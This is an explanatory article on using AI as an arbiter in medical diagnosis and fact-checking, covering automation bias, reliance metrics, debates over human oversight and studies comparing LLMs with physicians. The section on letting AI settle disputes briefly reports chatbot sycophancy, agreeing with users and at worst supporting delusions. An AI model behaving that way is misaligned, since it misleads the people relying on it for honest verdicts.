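# AI as an impartial arbiter in medical diagnosis and fact-checking, and the evidence on automation bias

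## What an arbiter does and how reliance on AI is measured

An arbiter is a person or system whose verdict settles a case when others disagree or are unsure. When two radiologists read the same breast X-ray differently, a third reader or a panel may decide whether the woman comes back for more tests. When two politicians give opposite accounts of the same statistic, newspapers and voters look to a fact-checking organisation. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of this work in both medicine and fact-checking. Image-reading software scores X-rays and skin photographs. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and answer in text, suggest diagnoses to doctors and patients and judge claims for anyone who asks. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on LLMs.

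Whether AI systems should settle disputes depends partly on how often they are right, whether they treat all sides alike, and how people respond to their answers. A doctor who works with a highly accurate program may drop a correct diagnosis because the program returned a wrong one, and a doctor who distrusts the program may reject its best corrections. Researchers measure both failures, but the same behaviour can look harmless or alarming depending on which cases a measure counts.

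### Four roles for a machine

A screener sorts cases before a person looks at them. In breast screening, software can score each X-ray for risk and send the low-scoring ones for less human review. In a newsroom, a program can scan speeches and posts and pick out sentences that make checkable claims. People may never look at what the screener passes over, so its most serious error is missing a case.

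An adviser produces an output that a human may accept, change or reject before deciding. For example, a doctor might type a patient's symptoms into a chatbot and get back a ranked list of possible diseases, or a fact-checker might edit a verdict drafted by an LLM. Psychologists studied such advice between humans long before AI. They call the recipient the judge, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues explain in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), and the judge is responsible for the final decision.

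A second reader judges the case without seeing the first reader's answer. Many breast screening programmes have two people read every X-ray, and software can replace one of them. In fact-checking, an LLM and a staff member separately rate the same claims, and an editor then reviews those where the ratings differ. A second reader is useful because of this separation, since readers who see each other's answers tend to make the same mistakes.

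The arbiter settles disagreements between the readers. In screening, this is normally an experienced radiologist or a panel. In fact-checking, a machine often does the job, although no one appointed it. For example, users of the social network X tag its built-in chatbot, Grok, under a contested post and treat the reply as settling the argument. X also runs a different kind of arbiter called Community Notes, in which users write notes on posts and X shows a note if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

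The same software can fill any of these roles, regardless of how it is labeled. Software labeled as an adviser is in effect an arbiter if nobody ever overrules it.

### Three properties of an impartial verdict

People who call a judge impartial may have several things in mind, and an AI system can have one of them without the others.

Equal accuracy across groups means that the system errs no more often for one group than for another. A tester splits the cases by group and compares the error rates, such as the share of melanomas a skin-cancer program misses on dark skin and on light skin, or how often a chatbot labels true statements as false when a conservative makes them and when a progressive does. Counting verdicts does not measure equal accuracy. If one party's politicians make more false claims, a perfectly accurate system will return more "false" verdicts against them, which the party's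 supporters may see as bias. If the system instead checked equal numbers of claims from each party and returned equal numbers of "false" verdicts, some of its verdicts would be wrong.

An arbiter's independence depends on who can influence its verdicts and what they stand to gain. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a human financial adviser who steers a client towards the products that pay the adviser the largest bonus. A diagnostic program from a company that also sells the treatment would raise the same worry. A chatbot that judges claims about its owner raises it too. Elon Musk, for example, controls both Grok and X, and many disputes on X are about him. A tester can examine ownership, funding and the operator's standing instructions to the model, then compare verdicts on claims about the owner with verdicts on similar claims about rivals.

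Finally, an arbiter should give the same verdict on the same evidence. LLMs usually choose each next word partly at random, so asking the same question twice can produce two different answers. Changing the question's wording or language can also change the answer. To measure consistency, testers submit an identical case many times, then alter a detail that should not matter, such as the speaker's party or the patient's type of insurance, and count how often the verdict changes.

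Evidence that an arbiter is consistent, independent or equally accurate for everyone is weak evidence that it has the other properties. For example, a program that misses every melanoma on dark skin is perfectly consistent, but it fails patients with dark skin. A coin toss is independent of any owner's interests and equally accurate for everyone, but it contradicts itself on half of its repeats.

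### Right by what standard

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which errors a system makes. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 have cancer. A reader who recalls 54 of those 60 for further tests, along with 497 of the 9,940 women without cancer, has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, but only about one in ten of the recalled women has cancer. The reader's overall accuracy is 95%, lower than the 99.4% a reader would score by clearing everyone and missing all 60 cancers.

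Sensitivity and specificity also apply to fact-checking if falsehood is treated as the disease. Sensitivity is then the share of false claims that the checker catches, and specificity is the share of true claims that it leaves alone. Many image-reading programs output a score, and the choice of cut-off trades sensitivity against specificity. A lower cut-off catches more cancers but also recalls more healthy women. Data can show how large both effects are, but someone has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer.

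All such figures depend on a reference standard, the answer that the scorers treat as true. For a suspicious lump in the breast, this is usually a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines tissue from the lump under a microscope. Pathologists disagree about borderline growths, and doctors do not take tissue from women whose X-rays looked normal, so researchers have to wait to see which of those women develop cancer. Still, the tissue exists independently of anyone's opinion of the radiologist or the software, and the later course of an illness can reveal a mistake. Tests that use vignettes, which are written patient cases, have a weaker reference standard when the right answer is whatever a panel of experts agreed on.

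Political claims are even harder to judge. For example, someone may say that a government cut health spending in a year when spending rose in cash terms but fell per person after inflation. Two fact-checkers may agree on every number and still reach different verdicts, because the verdict depends on what the speaker meant and what listeners understood. Studies therefore score AI systems against the ratings of professional fact-checkers or a panel, and people on one side of the dispute may see those raters as taking sides.

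A score against such a standard measures agreement with the raters. If the raters are wrong on 10% of a set of true-or-false claims, a flawless system scores 90%, while a system that copies the raters, errors included, scores 100%. If the raters' errors favour one party, the system that copies them will also pass a test of equal accuracy across parties.

### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the clinic

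Research on how machines affect human judgment began in aviation. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a 1996 NASA Ames Research Center paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described how computers had come to fly aircraft, calculate fuel-efficient routes and diagnose malfunctions. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves, so that its errors become the user's. In a study of pilots flying simulated scenarios with modern electronic instruments, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues traced this bias to the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

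Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of omission when they miss something because the machine did not flag it. They make an error of commission when they follow the machine's wrong advice, even when other information at hand contradicts it.

People also miss things without any machine, and an experiment in Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, separated these misses from those caused by relying on one. Eighty students flew simulated flights. Each kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. Skitka told this half that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100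 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and 23% followed all six. They put the aid's reliability at about 82% when it was really 94%, so overestimating its reliability does not explain these errors. The aided group still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for the unaided group, because the aid helped on the many events where it worked.

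The balance between omission and commission errors varies with the setting, so results from students at a desktop simulator may not hold for airline crews. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), cites a 1997 aviation study in which Mosier's team found a 55% omission error rate and no commission errors.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's systematic review *Automation bias* (2011, in print 2012) brought the concept into medicine. It covered clinical decision support, software that advises on diagnoses or prescriptions, and its conclusion resembled Skitka's result. Most studies found better performance with the software but often missed the new errors it introduced.

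PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a patient-safety trade article, describes commission errors in a drug mix-up at a real hospital. A pharmacy worker accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, in the ordering system instead of Dilantin, a seizure drug. A nurse then noticed that the dispensing cabinet's display disagreed with a handwritten entry in the patient's medication record, and believed the display. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour because the software did not mark it makes the corresponding omission error. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians reportedly defer most when a machine classes a case as normal, which is also when nothing prompts them to look again.

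Goddard's thesis also estimates the size of the effect by pooling four experiments published between 1995 and 2009, three on computer readings of heart traces and one on medication orders. Clinicians made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases when they saw wrong computer output, and in 172 of 407 when they did not see it. The pooled estimate is a 26% higher risk of error (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). All of this evidence concerns software much older than LLMs. Fluent and confident prose might well make people defer more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern but found no studies that had tested it directly.

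### Two rates of reliance

People can defer to AI too much, but they also reject correct advice, which researchers call under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, lists causes of under-reliance that include a person's confidence in deciding without help and a settled belief that the machine's advice is inferior.

How often people agree with an AI doesn't show whether their reliance on it is good or bad. A doctor and a program that agree in nine cases out of ten may both be competent. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have each person commit to an answer, see the AI's advice, and then keep or change the answer. They exclude cases where the first answer matches the advice, because a person who keeps that answer could be relying on either the AI or their own judgment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes these cases for the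 same reason. Two rates describe what people do in the remaining cases.

The correct-advice adoption rate is the share of cases in which the human switched to the AI's answer, counting only cases where the human was wrong at first and the AI was right. Some papers call it relative AI reliance (RAIR).

The wrong-advice resistance rate, also called relative self-reliance (RSR), applies to cases where the human was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the human kept the right answer.

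Both rates run from 0 to 1, and ideally both would be 1. A person who always takes the AI's answer scores 1 on adoption and 0 on resistance, and a person who never takes it scores the reverse. Someone who switches at random in 30% of disagreements scores 0.3 on adoption and 0.7 on resistance. Rates that add up to 1 therefore show no ability to tell good advice from bad, even if one of them is high.

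That check changes how to read Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They recruited 200 people online to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with advice from a support vector machine, a fairly simple text classifier. The classifier was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. Participants who saw only its verdict had an adoption rate of 29.6% and a resistance rate of 71.9%. This means they switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, which is about what they would have done if they had switched at random, though Schemmer and colleagues take the high resistance rate as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. A second group also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the classifier. They switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time,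 a modest sign that they could tell the two apart.

Some studies don't ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) sorts decisions by whether the AI was right and whether the participant's verdict matched the AI's, calling the rejection of wrong advice a "corrective override" and the rejection of right advice a "detrimental override". Leaving out the first answer is closer to ordinary work, where doctors rarely write down a diagnosis before opening the software. But easy cases, on which participants would have agreed with the AI anyway, make them look better at following good advice than they are.

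### When a human veto raises accuracy

According to *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025), the central promise of keeping a human in the loop is that the human should be able to complement the AI. An invented example shows what that takes. A doctor and an AI system each judge the same 1,000 cases. The doctor alone gets 750 right and the AI alone 850. The doctor then sees the AI's answers and makes the final decisions, with an adoption rate of 0.64 and a resistance rate of 0.65. The example assumes that answers they agree on stand and that cases both get wrong stay wrong. The two rates are realistic, since *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same pair for 46 physicians who answered dermatology questions with an assistant built on Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

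| Before the doctor sees the advice | Cases | Finally right | Finally wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 680 | 680 | 0 |
| Only the doctor right | 70 | 45.5 | 24.5 |
| Only the AI right | 170 | 108.8 | 61.2 |
| Both wrong | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 834.3 | 165.7 |

The pair gets about 834 cases right. That is 84 more than the doctor alone and 16 fewer than the AI alone.

The table also shows why published figures on automation bias are hard to compare. The doctor gives up 24.5 correct answers because of wrong advice. That is 2.5% of all cases, or 35% of the cases where the doctor was right at first and the advice was wrong. Goddard's thesis reports that clinicians in four studies switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. Those are percentages of all cases, so they should not be compared with a resistance rate.

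To see what the veto contributes, start from the AI's 850 correct answers. Every time the doctor overrides a wrong answer with a right one, the total goes up by one. Every time the doctor overrides a right answer with a wrong one, it goes down by one. Here the doctor makes 45.5 correct overrides and 61.2 mistaken ones, and 850 + 45.5 − 61.2 gives 834.3. A human veto therefore raises accuracy above the AI's own only if correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones. In symbols, with adoption rate *a* and resistance rate *r*, the condition is

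*r* × (cases only the doctor gets right) > (1 − *a*) × (cases only the AI gets right).

This doctor would need an adoption rate above 0.73 to beat the AI if the resistance rate stayed at 0.65, or a resistance rate above 0.87 if the adoption rate stayed at 0.64.

How often people override an AI is a poor measure of whether they override it when it is wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. Their final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3%, if they override only correct answers, to 100%, if they override only errors.

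A better AI makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose a new version gets 930 cases right while the doctor stays at 750. Both are right on 720 cases, only the doctor on 30, and only the AI on 210. At the same two rates, the doctor and AI together get 874 cases right. That is 40 more than before, but their shortfall against the AI alone has grown from 16 cases to 56.

Whether a doctor should ever override an AI depends largely on whether its errors have a pattern the doctor can see. Schemmer and colleagues note that if the errors look random to the doctor, the most accurate policy is to always follow whichever of the two is right more often. But if the AI fails on blurred images, a doctor who overrides it only on those images could easily be more accurate than that policy.

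The rule treats all errors as equal, but in medicine they seldom are. If one missed cancer is as bad as ten needless biopsies, a veto that catches a few cancers can justify a larger number of mistaken overrides, so the comparison has to weight each error by its harm.

It also assumes that someone knows which overrides were correct. Suppose the 1,000 cases are political claims, an editor takes the doctor's place, and the reference standard is wrong on eight of the 61 overrides it scores as mistaken. Correcting those eight lowers the AI's total to 842 and raises the pair's to 842.3, so the editor's veto, which had appeared to lower the total, raises it slightly.

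## Three views on who should have the last word

People disagree about who should have the last word when AI gives verdicts in medicine and the news. Some would let AI settle cases, or at least correct human verdicts. Others want AI to advise and a responsible human to decide. A third group doubts that having a person check every AI output offers much protection, and would rather give people and AI separate work.

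### Let AI settle the case

The argument for AI as a referee of public disputes starts from the fact that people already use it as one. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews gives an example from X. After an agent of the US immigration service ICE shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, the investor Paul Graham posted about the killing, and people on the tech right attacked him for it. Some of those who replied asked Grok whether Good had been trying to run the agent over. Grok's answer was no. In response to another question, its answer was that the agent had no justification for using lethal force. Matthews reports that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 give similar answers. He thinks the case shows that Grok does not simply reproduce Elon Musk's politics, even though Musk's company trained it.

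Matthews expects LLMs to make people's views of the world more alike. Developers train them on very similar text, and a chatbot that knows nothing about its user gives everyone roughly the same answer, whereas a social media feed shows each person different posts. He compares LLMs to American television news in the mid-1960s, when 90% of the sets in use at dinner time showed one of three network newscasts. A shared view can still be narrow or slanted. Matthews recalls that in 1961 the head of CBS fired a journalist for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who challenged racial segregation on buses.

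The philosopher Dan Williams builds on Matthews. He calls LLMs' effect on public opinion "technocratising", a term that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces to his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. In passages quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), Williams argues that social media took influence away from experts and that LLMs give it back. Part of his reasoning is that AI companies hope to make huge profits by selling expert-level answers, and false or partisan answers would spoil the product and expose the companies to legal trouble and bad publicity. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) also contrasts AI companies with social media companies, which lack this incentive to spread accurate information.

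If four chatbots interpret a video the same way, their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent judgments would be, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 LLMs. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, models that picked at random among the wrong ones would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

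The appeal to expert consensus also works best where a consensus exists. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 LLMs with a panel of elite economists on 885 economic propositions. The models mostly leaned the same way as the panel, but they did systematically worse when the economists disagreed. Experts also disagree on many of the disputes that people would like an arbiter to settle.

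Roper's own objection is that people who move from newspapers to chatbots exchange one set of owners for another, and he thinks the new owners have no interest in challenging the powerful. He adds that an AI company can alter the evidence as well as the verdict, since Google has begun rewriting the headlines of news stories without their publishers' permission. Matthews worries more about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, which at its worst supports delusions. He suspects this happens to a minority of users after long exchanges, but he admits he does not know. If it is common, a chatbot would tell each person in a dispute that they are right.

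In medicine, the argument for AI rests on accuracy and access. In *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (Kolata, 2026), Dr Krumholz, who co-founded two start-ups that use AI to interpret medical scans and data, says AI already diagnoses better than physicians can. Dr Chen, who has not worked with AI companies, told Kolata that he and many colleagues now have to ask when to "get out of the way and let a computer take over".

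Without a chatbot, patients who can't find the right expert may get no answer at all. In an article excerpted in Harvard Medical School's *Raj Manrai co-wrote this First Opinion piece in STAT*, Raj Manrai and Adam Rodman describe a mother who took her son to 17 physicians about his chronic pain without getting a diagnosis. She put his MRI reports and medical history into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it. One success doesn't show how often ChatGPT misleads such families, but it shows why they use it. A chatbot is also available at any hour and costs little or nothing.

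The most quoted version of the medical claim comes from Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and the drug-discovery start-up Manas AI. According to Moneywise's *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman says doctors who don't use AI*, he argued that doctors who do not consult AI on difficult cases are "bordering on committing malpractice". But Hoffman was only telling doctors to get a second opinion, which they can still ignore. His claim supports AI as an arbiter only if doctors often reject correct second opinions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes critics of human review who believe that doctors frequently do this, dismissing accurate suggestions in favour of their own first impressions. These critics conclude that when AI is consistently better at a task, a human reviewer adds "noise rather than signal". Their argument describes the case where mistaken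 overrides outnumber correct ones.

### Let AI advise and a human decide

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, says that chatbots "aren't fact checkers". In February 2026 its reporters began asking three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 a neutrally worded question about each claim they checked, just before publishing their own article on it. Over five months they recorded 39 major errors. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all treated a fake picture of a broken aeroplane window as real.

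Full Fact did not say how many answers it checked in total, so the count gives no error rate. Its stronger argument is that the chatbots were unreliable on breaking news, when they had few trustworthy accounts to draw on, and that several gave the right answer once Full Fact had published its article, often citing it. A chatbot that needs a fact-checker's article to get a claim right cannot replace the fact-checker. Full Fact also points out that no independent body systematically evaluates these services in the public interest, and it advises readers to look for primary sources.

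The companies disputed the test. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a channel for software developers instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Full Fact's articles were presumably online, so the result is weak evidence of how Gemini handles a claim that nobody has checked yet.

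Doctors who want a human to decide may still believe that AI can diagnose. Rodman, who co-wrote the article about the boy with chronic pain, also worked on a study in which OpenAI's o1-preview did better than attending physicians at diagnosing emergency department patients from their records. Yet in an interview with Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, he described the model's proper role as "a second set of eyes". He said LLMs are good at working with information that a physician has gathered but poor at much of the gathering, which includes examining the patient, hearing hesitation in a voice and calling other people to fill in the history. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, noted that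 the study's task was to suggest possible diagnoses as a second opinion, which is a different job from managing a patient in real time.

Part of this argument may weaken as chatbots get more information. The physician Robert Wachter writes in *ChatGPT Health* that a creatinine reading of 1.1, from a blood test of kidney function, may be fine in a muscular athlete but a sign of early kidney failure in a frail elderly person. He had been reluctant to recommend general chatbots to patients, partly because loading their records was clumsy. Better access to records would fix that problem, but a chatbot still could not do a physical exam, such as pressing on a patient's abdomen.

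A more accurate diagnosis does not tell doctors what a patient wants. Parejo Guzmán, in *IA en los hospitales*, gives the examples of a patient who refuses a blood transfusion and one who has wishes about the end of life. Many AI systems cannot take such convictions into account, and enabling them to do so would mean giving them sensitive data about people's religion. This is a good reason not to let software choose a treatment, but a weaker reason to keep it from settling a diagnosis, because whether a patient has leukaemia does not depend on whether she would accept a transfusion.

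Someone also has to answer for mistakes. In a trial of an LLM tool, AI Consult, at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, the software showed clinicians a green, yellow or red alert as they typed notes. Clinicians could ignore the alerts, and they remained responsible for every diagnosis, prescription and referral. In University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial, called its findings "reassuring but also sobering" because the tool appeared safe and improved aspects of decision-making but produced no measurable benefit to patients. His caution also applies to giving such a tool the last word, since decisions that seem better may not make patients healthier.

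The physician Dhruv Khullar recommends treating AI as a guide and not a god, according to Tradeoffs' *Should I Trust AI to Diagnose Me* (2025). He often asks it for a second opinion, but only after reaching his own diagnosis. Hoffman wants doctors to do roughly the same, but the two differ on cases where the doctor has seen the AI's answer and still disagrees with it.

*IA en salud* (Infobae, 2026), an opinion article, argues that a doctor's final authority is only nominal if accepting a recommendation takes one click and questioning it means reconstructing information and completing paperwork. It proposes that hospitals run simulations before they adopt a tool, to see whether staff catch its errors. The simulations should include correct recommendations too, because rejecting good advice can also harm patients.

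### Give people and AI separate work

Critics of human oversight think these conditions are rarely met in practice. *Beyond Automation*, an article on medical responsibility, warns that automation bias can turn a clinician into a "procedural confirmer" of the machine's output. The position paper *The Human Oversight Fallacy* accepts that oversight is necessary but argues that the European Union's AI Act now conceives of it in a way that risks remaining "an illusion of control". It proposes building control into the structure of a system and stress-testing the system, so that less depends on a person approving outputs afterwards.

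This criticism also applies to the argument from accountability. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the work of Ben Green, who found that empirical evidence does not support policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms. The post also borrows the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator may take the blame for a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers. A doctor who signs off hundreds of AI readings a day is formally accountable for them, but that may not make patients any safer.

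Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have suggested an alternative for radiology, in which radiologists and AI stop doing the same task. In their editorial in the journal *Radiology*, they argue that judging the same image together brings out both automation bias and its opposite, under-reliance, which they call automation neglect. Radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves", Rajpurkar said in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*.

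They describe three ways to divide the work between AI and radiologists. AI can go first, for example by pulling the relevant history from a patient's records before the radiologist interprets the scan. The radiologist can go first, with AI then drafting the report and suggesting follow-up. Or a hospital can allocate whole cases, so that AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and both work on the rest. A trauma centre might let AI go first on chest X-rays overnight and have the doctor go first when teaching trainees. Rajpurkar has a commercial stake in the field because he co-founded a2z Radiology AI, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*.

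Allocation beats the AI alone only if the doctor gets more of the handed-over cases right than the AI would have. In the invented example of 1,000 cases, the doctor alone got 750 right, the AI alone 850, and the doctor with a veto over the AI about 834. Suppose instead that the AI decides the 600 cases on which it is most confident, and the doctor decides the other 400 without seeing its answers. If the AI gets 580 of its cases right and the doctor gets 300, the total is 880. The AI would have got only 270 of the doctor's cases right, so handing them over gained 30 correct answers.

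But if the AI's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, it gets 85% of its 600 cases right, which is 510, and the total drops to 810. That is worse than either the AI alone or the doctor with a veto. Under allocation, the people who design the sorting have to predict where the AI's errors will fall, rather than leaving the doctor to notice them one at a time, as a veto does.

Allocation also gives AI the last word on some cases. If software clears a scan as normal and no radiologist looks at it, nobody can correct a missed tumour until the patient has symptoms or another scan. Letting AI go first carries a similar risk, because a radiologist who starts from an AI summary of the records may not know what the summary left out. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy and later outcomes, and for a new certification pathway for clinical AI. They are also waiting for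 general systems that can handle the range of tasks a senior trainee does, which Rajpurkar said do not exist yet.

A newsroom could divide its work in a similar way, with a chatbot handling repeats of claims that staff have already checked and staff checking the new ones. Full Fact's trial suggests that staff would need to monitor even the chatbot's answers on repeated claims. Two Gemini models still treated a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real after Full Fact had published its correction.

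Dividing the work between people and AI could, over time, make people worse at overseeing the AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee AI through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them that practice. Radiologists who see only the difficult scans might become very good at those, or they might lose their sense of what a normal scan looks like.

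### The questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as whether a patient is entitled to a human decision even when it is less accurate. But much of it depends on five questions that researchers can test.

- How accurate is AI compared with the people who would otherwise decide? The case for AI as an arbiter needs it to be better on real patients and fresh claims, including the difficult ones that lead to disputes.
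- Do people and AI working together do better than either alone? If they do, there is a strong reason to keep a human decision-maker. If they do worse than the AI alone, the human veto needs some other justification.
- Can people tell when AI is wrong? Those who want a human to decide are counting on doctors and editors to catch errors without throwing out good advice. Rajpurkar and Topol's proposal assumes that they often can't.
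- Is AI impartial? Matthews and Williams need chatbots to treat political sides alike whoever owns them, and a diagnostic system needs to work equally well for different groups of patients. The fair comparison is with human doctors and fact-checkers, who have biases of their own.
- Do safeguards work? A doctor might have to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, as Khullar does by habit, or the software might show how uncertain it is. If measures like these reduce deference to wrong advice without making people reject right advice, there is less need to separate the work.

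## Whether AI diagnoses more accurately than doctors

In April 2026 *Science* published *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, which compared doctors with OpenAI's o1 models. Newer models had already replaced o1 by then. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) first gave o1-preview, an early release, five sets of written problems on which other researchers had already tested doctors. They then compared o1 with two doctors on the records of 76 emergency patients in Boston. The models did better than the doctors on most measures, though the margins varied widely.

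### Five sets of written problems

The largest set came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes puzzling cases with their solutions. On 143 of these, o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list of possibilities 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. A list can help a doctor even if the correct diagnosis is fourth, because it may remind her of a disease she had not considered. But an arbiter has to pick one answer, so 52% is the relevant figure. On 101 of the cases, o1-preview did better than a group of doctors by both measures.

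OpenAI may have trained o1-preview on some of these cases and their solutions. To check, Brodeur and colleagues compared the model's accuracy on cases from before and after its training data ended. Accuracy was 79.8% on the older cases and 73.5% on the newer ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Memorisation is less of a concern with six other vignettes, which have never been released publicly. The median score was 97% for o1-preview and 74% for doctors using conventional resources. The model's estimated advantage was 20.2 percentage points, but with only six vignettes the 95% confidence interval was wide, from −0.4 to 40.9, so the data are consistent with both a very large advantage and none.

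o1-preview's lead over doctors was widest on treatment and other next steps, where its median score was 89%, against 34% for doctors with conventional resources and 41% for doctors who could also use GPT-4. This test had only five vignettes, and the scoring followed the consensus of 25 experts.

Raters scored written reasoning on 20 teaching cases and gave full marks to 78 of 80 write-ups by o1-preview and 28 of 80 by attending physicians, who are fully qualified doctors. Thorough documentation takes a doctor far longer than it takes software. Patients have more at stake in whether the list of possible diagnoses covers the "cannot-miss" ones, dangerous conditions that a doctor has to consider early even when they are unlikely. The median share that o1-preview covered was 92%, not significantly higher than for doctors or GPT-4.

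The last set consisted of five primary care cases, for which 553 clinicians in an earlier study had estimated the chance of a disease before and after a test result. Their estimates varied far more than o1-preview's. On a case of cardiac ischaemia, in which too little blood reaches the heart, o1-preview's estimate after the test result was also much closer to the reference answer than the clinicians'.

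### Seventy-six emergency patients

Clinicians usually tidy up cases before publishing them or teaching from them, which may make the cases easier for an AI system, so Brodeur and colleagues used records as hospital staff had written them for the emergency comparison. They took 76 random cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and cut each record off at three points: triage on arrival, the first assessment by an emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, o1 and two attending physicians listed up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told the source, and when asked to guess it, they almost always answered "can't tell".

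The table gives the share of patients for whom the list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, when doctors know least about the patient, o1 had its largest lead and was right about nine more patients than the better of the two doctors. By admission, its lead had shrunk to two patients and was no longer statistically significant. The two doctors differed by seven patients at admission, so a third doctor might well have matched or beaten o1.

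*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) shows how much the choice of doctors can affect a comparison with AI. It compares Doctorina, a medical AI system, with eight physicians on primary care cases. Doctorina's top diagnosis was right more often than each physician's, but its lead ranged from 6.7 to 46.7 percentage points. Each physician judged only about 30 cases, so some of that range is due to chance.

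The two Boston doctors were also specialists in internal medicine, but emergency physicians normally handle the first two stages. A comparison with emergency physicians might have produced a smaller gap at triage.

The raters gave the same score to only 54% of the lists. Their kappa was 0.51, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is a weakness in the reference standard, but it probably doesn't explain the result. The raters did not know which lists came from o1, and random disagreement between raters tends to hide a real difference rather than create one.

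Rodman, one of the study's authors, told KIOS that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department" (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors*, 2026). He doubted that it would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

### An AI agent that orders its own tests

Hospital staff had already gathered everything that o1 read, whereas MIRA, a system from a team led by TU Dresden, has to decide what information to gather. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o inside a simulated hospital record system, where it can take more than 85,000 actions, according to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026). It can question the patient, order blood tests and scans, prescribe drugs and arrange admission. Another LLM plays the patient, answering from a real patient's documented history.

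Nature Asia reports that in a study published in *Nature* in June 2026, MIRA's diagnostic accuracy averaged 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for a panel of physicians. The physicians worked on 311 of the cases, using the same simulated system.

*Nature* also released the referees' reports on *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The first draft compared MIRA with six doctors, four of them still in training, and the referees objected that outperforming this group proved little. The team then recruited four board-certified physicians with seven to 11 years of experience, and MIRA outperformed them too.

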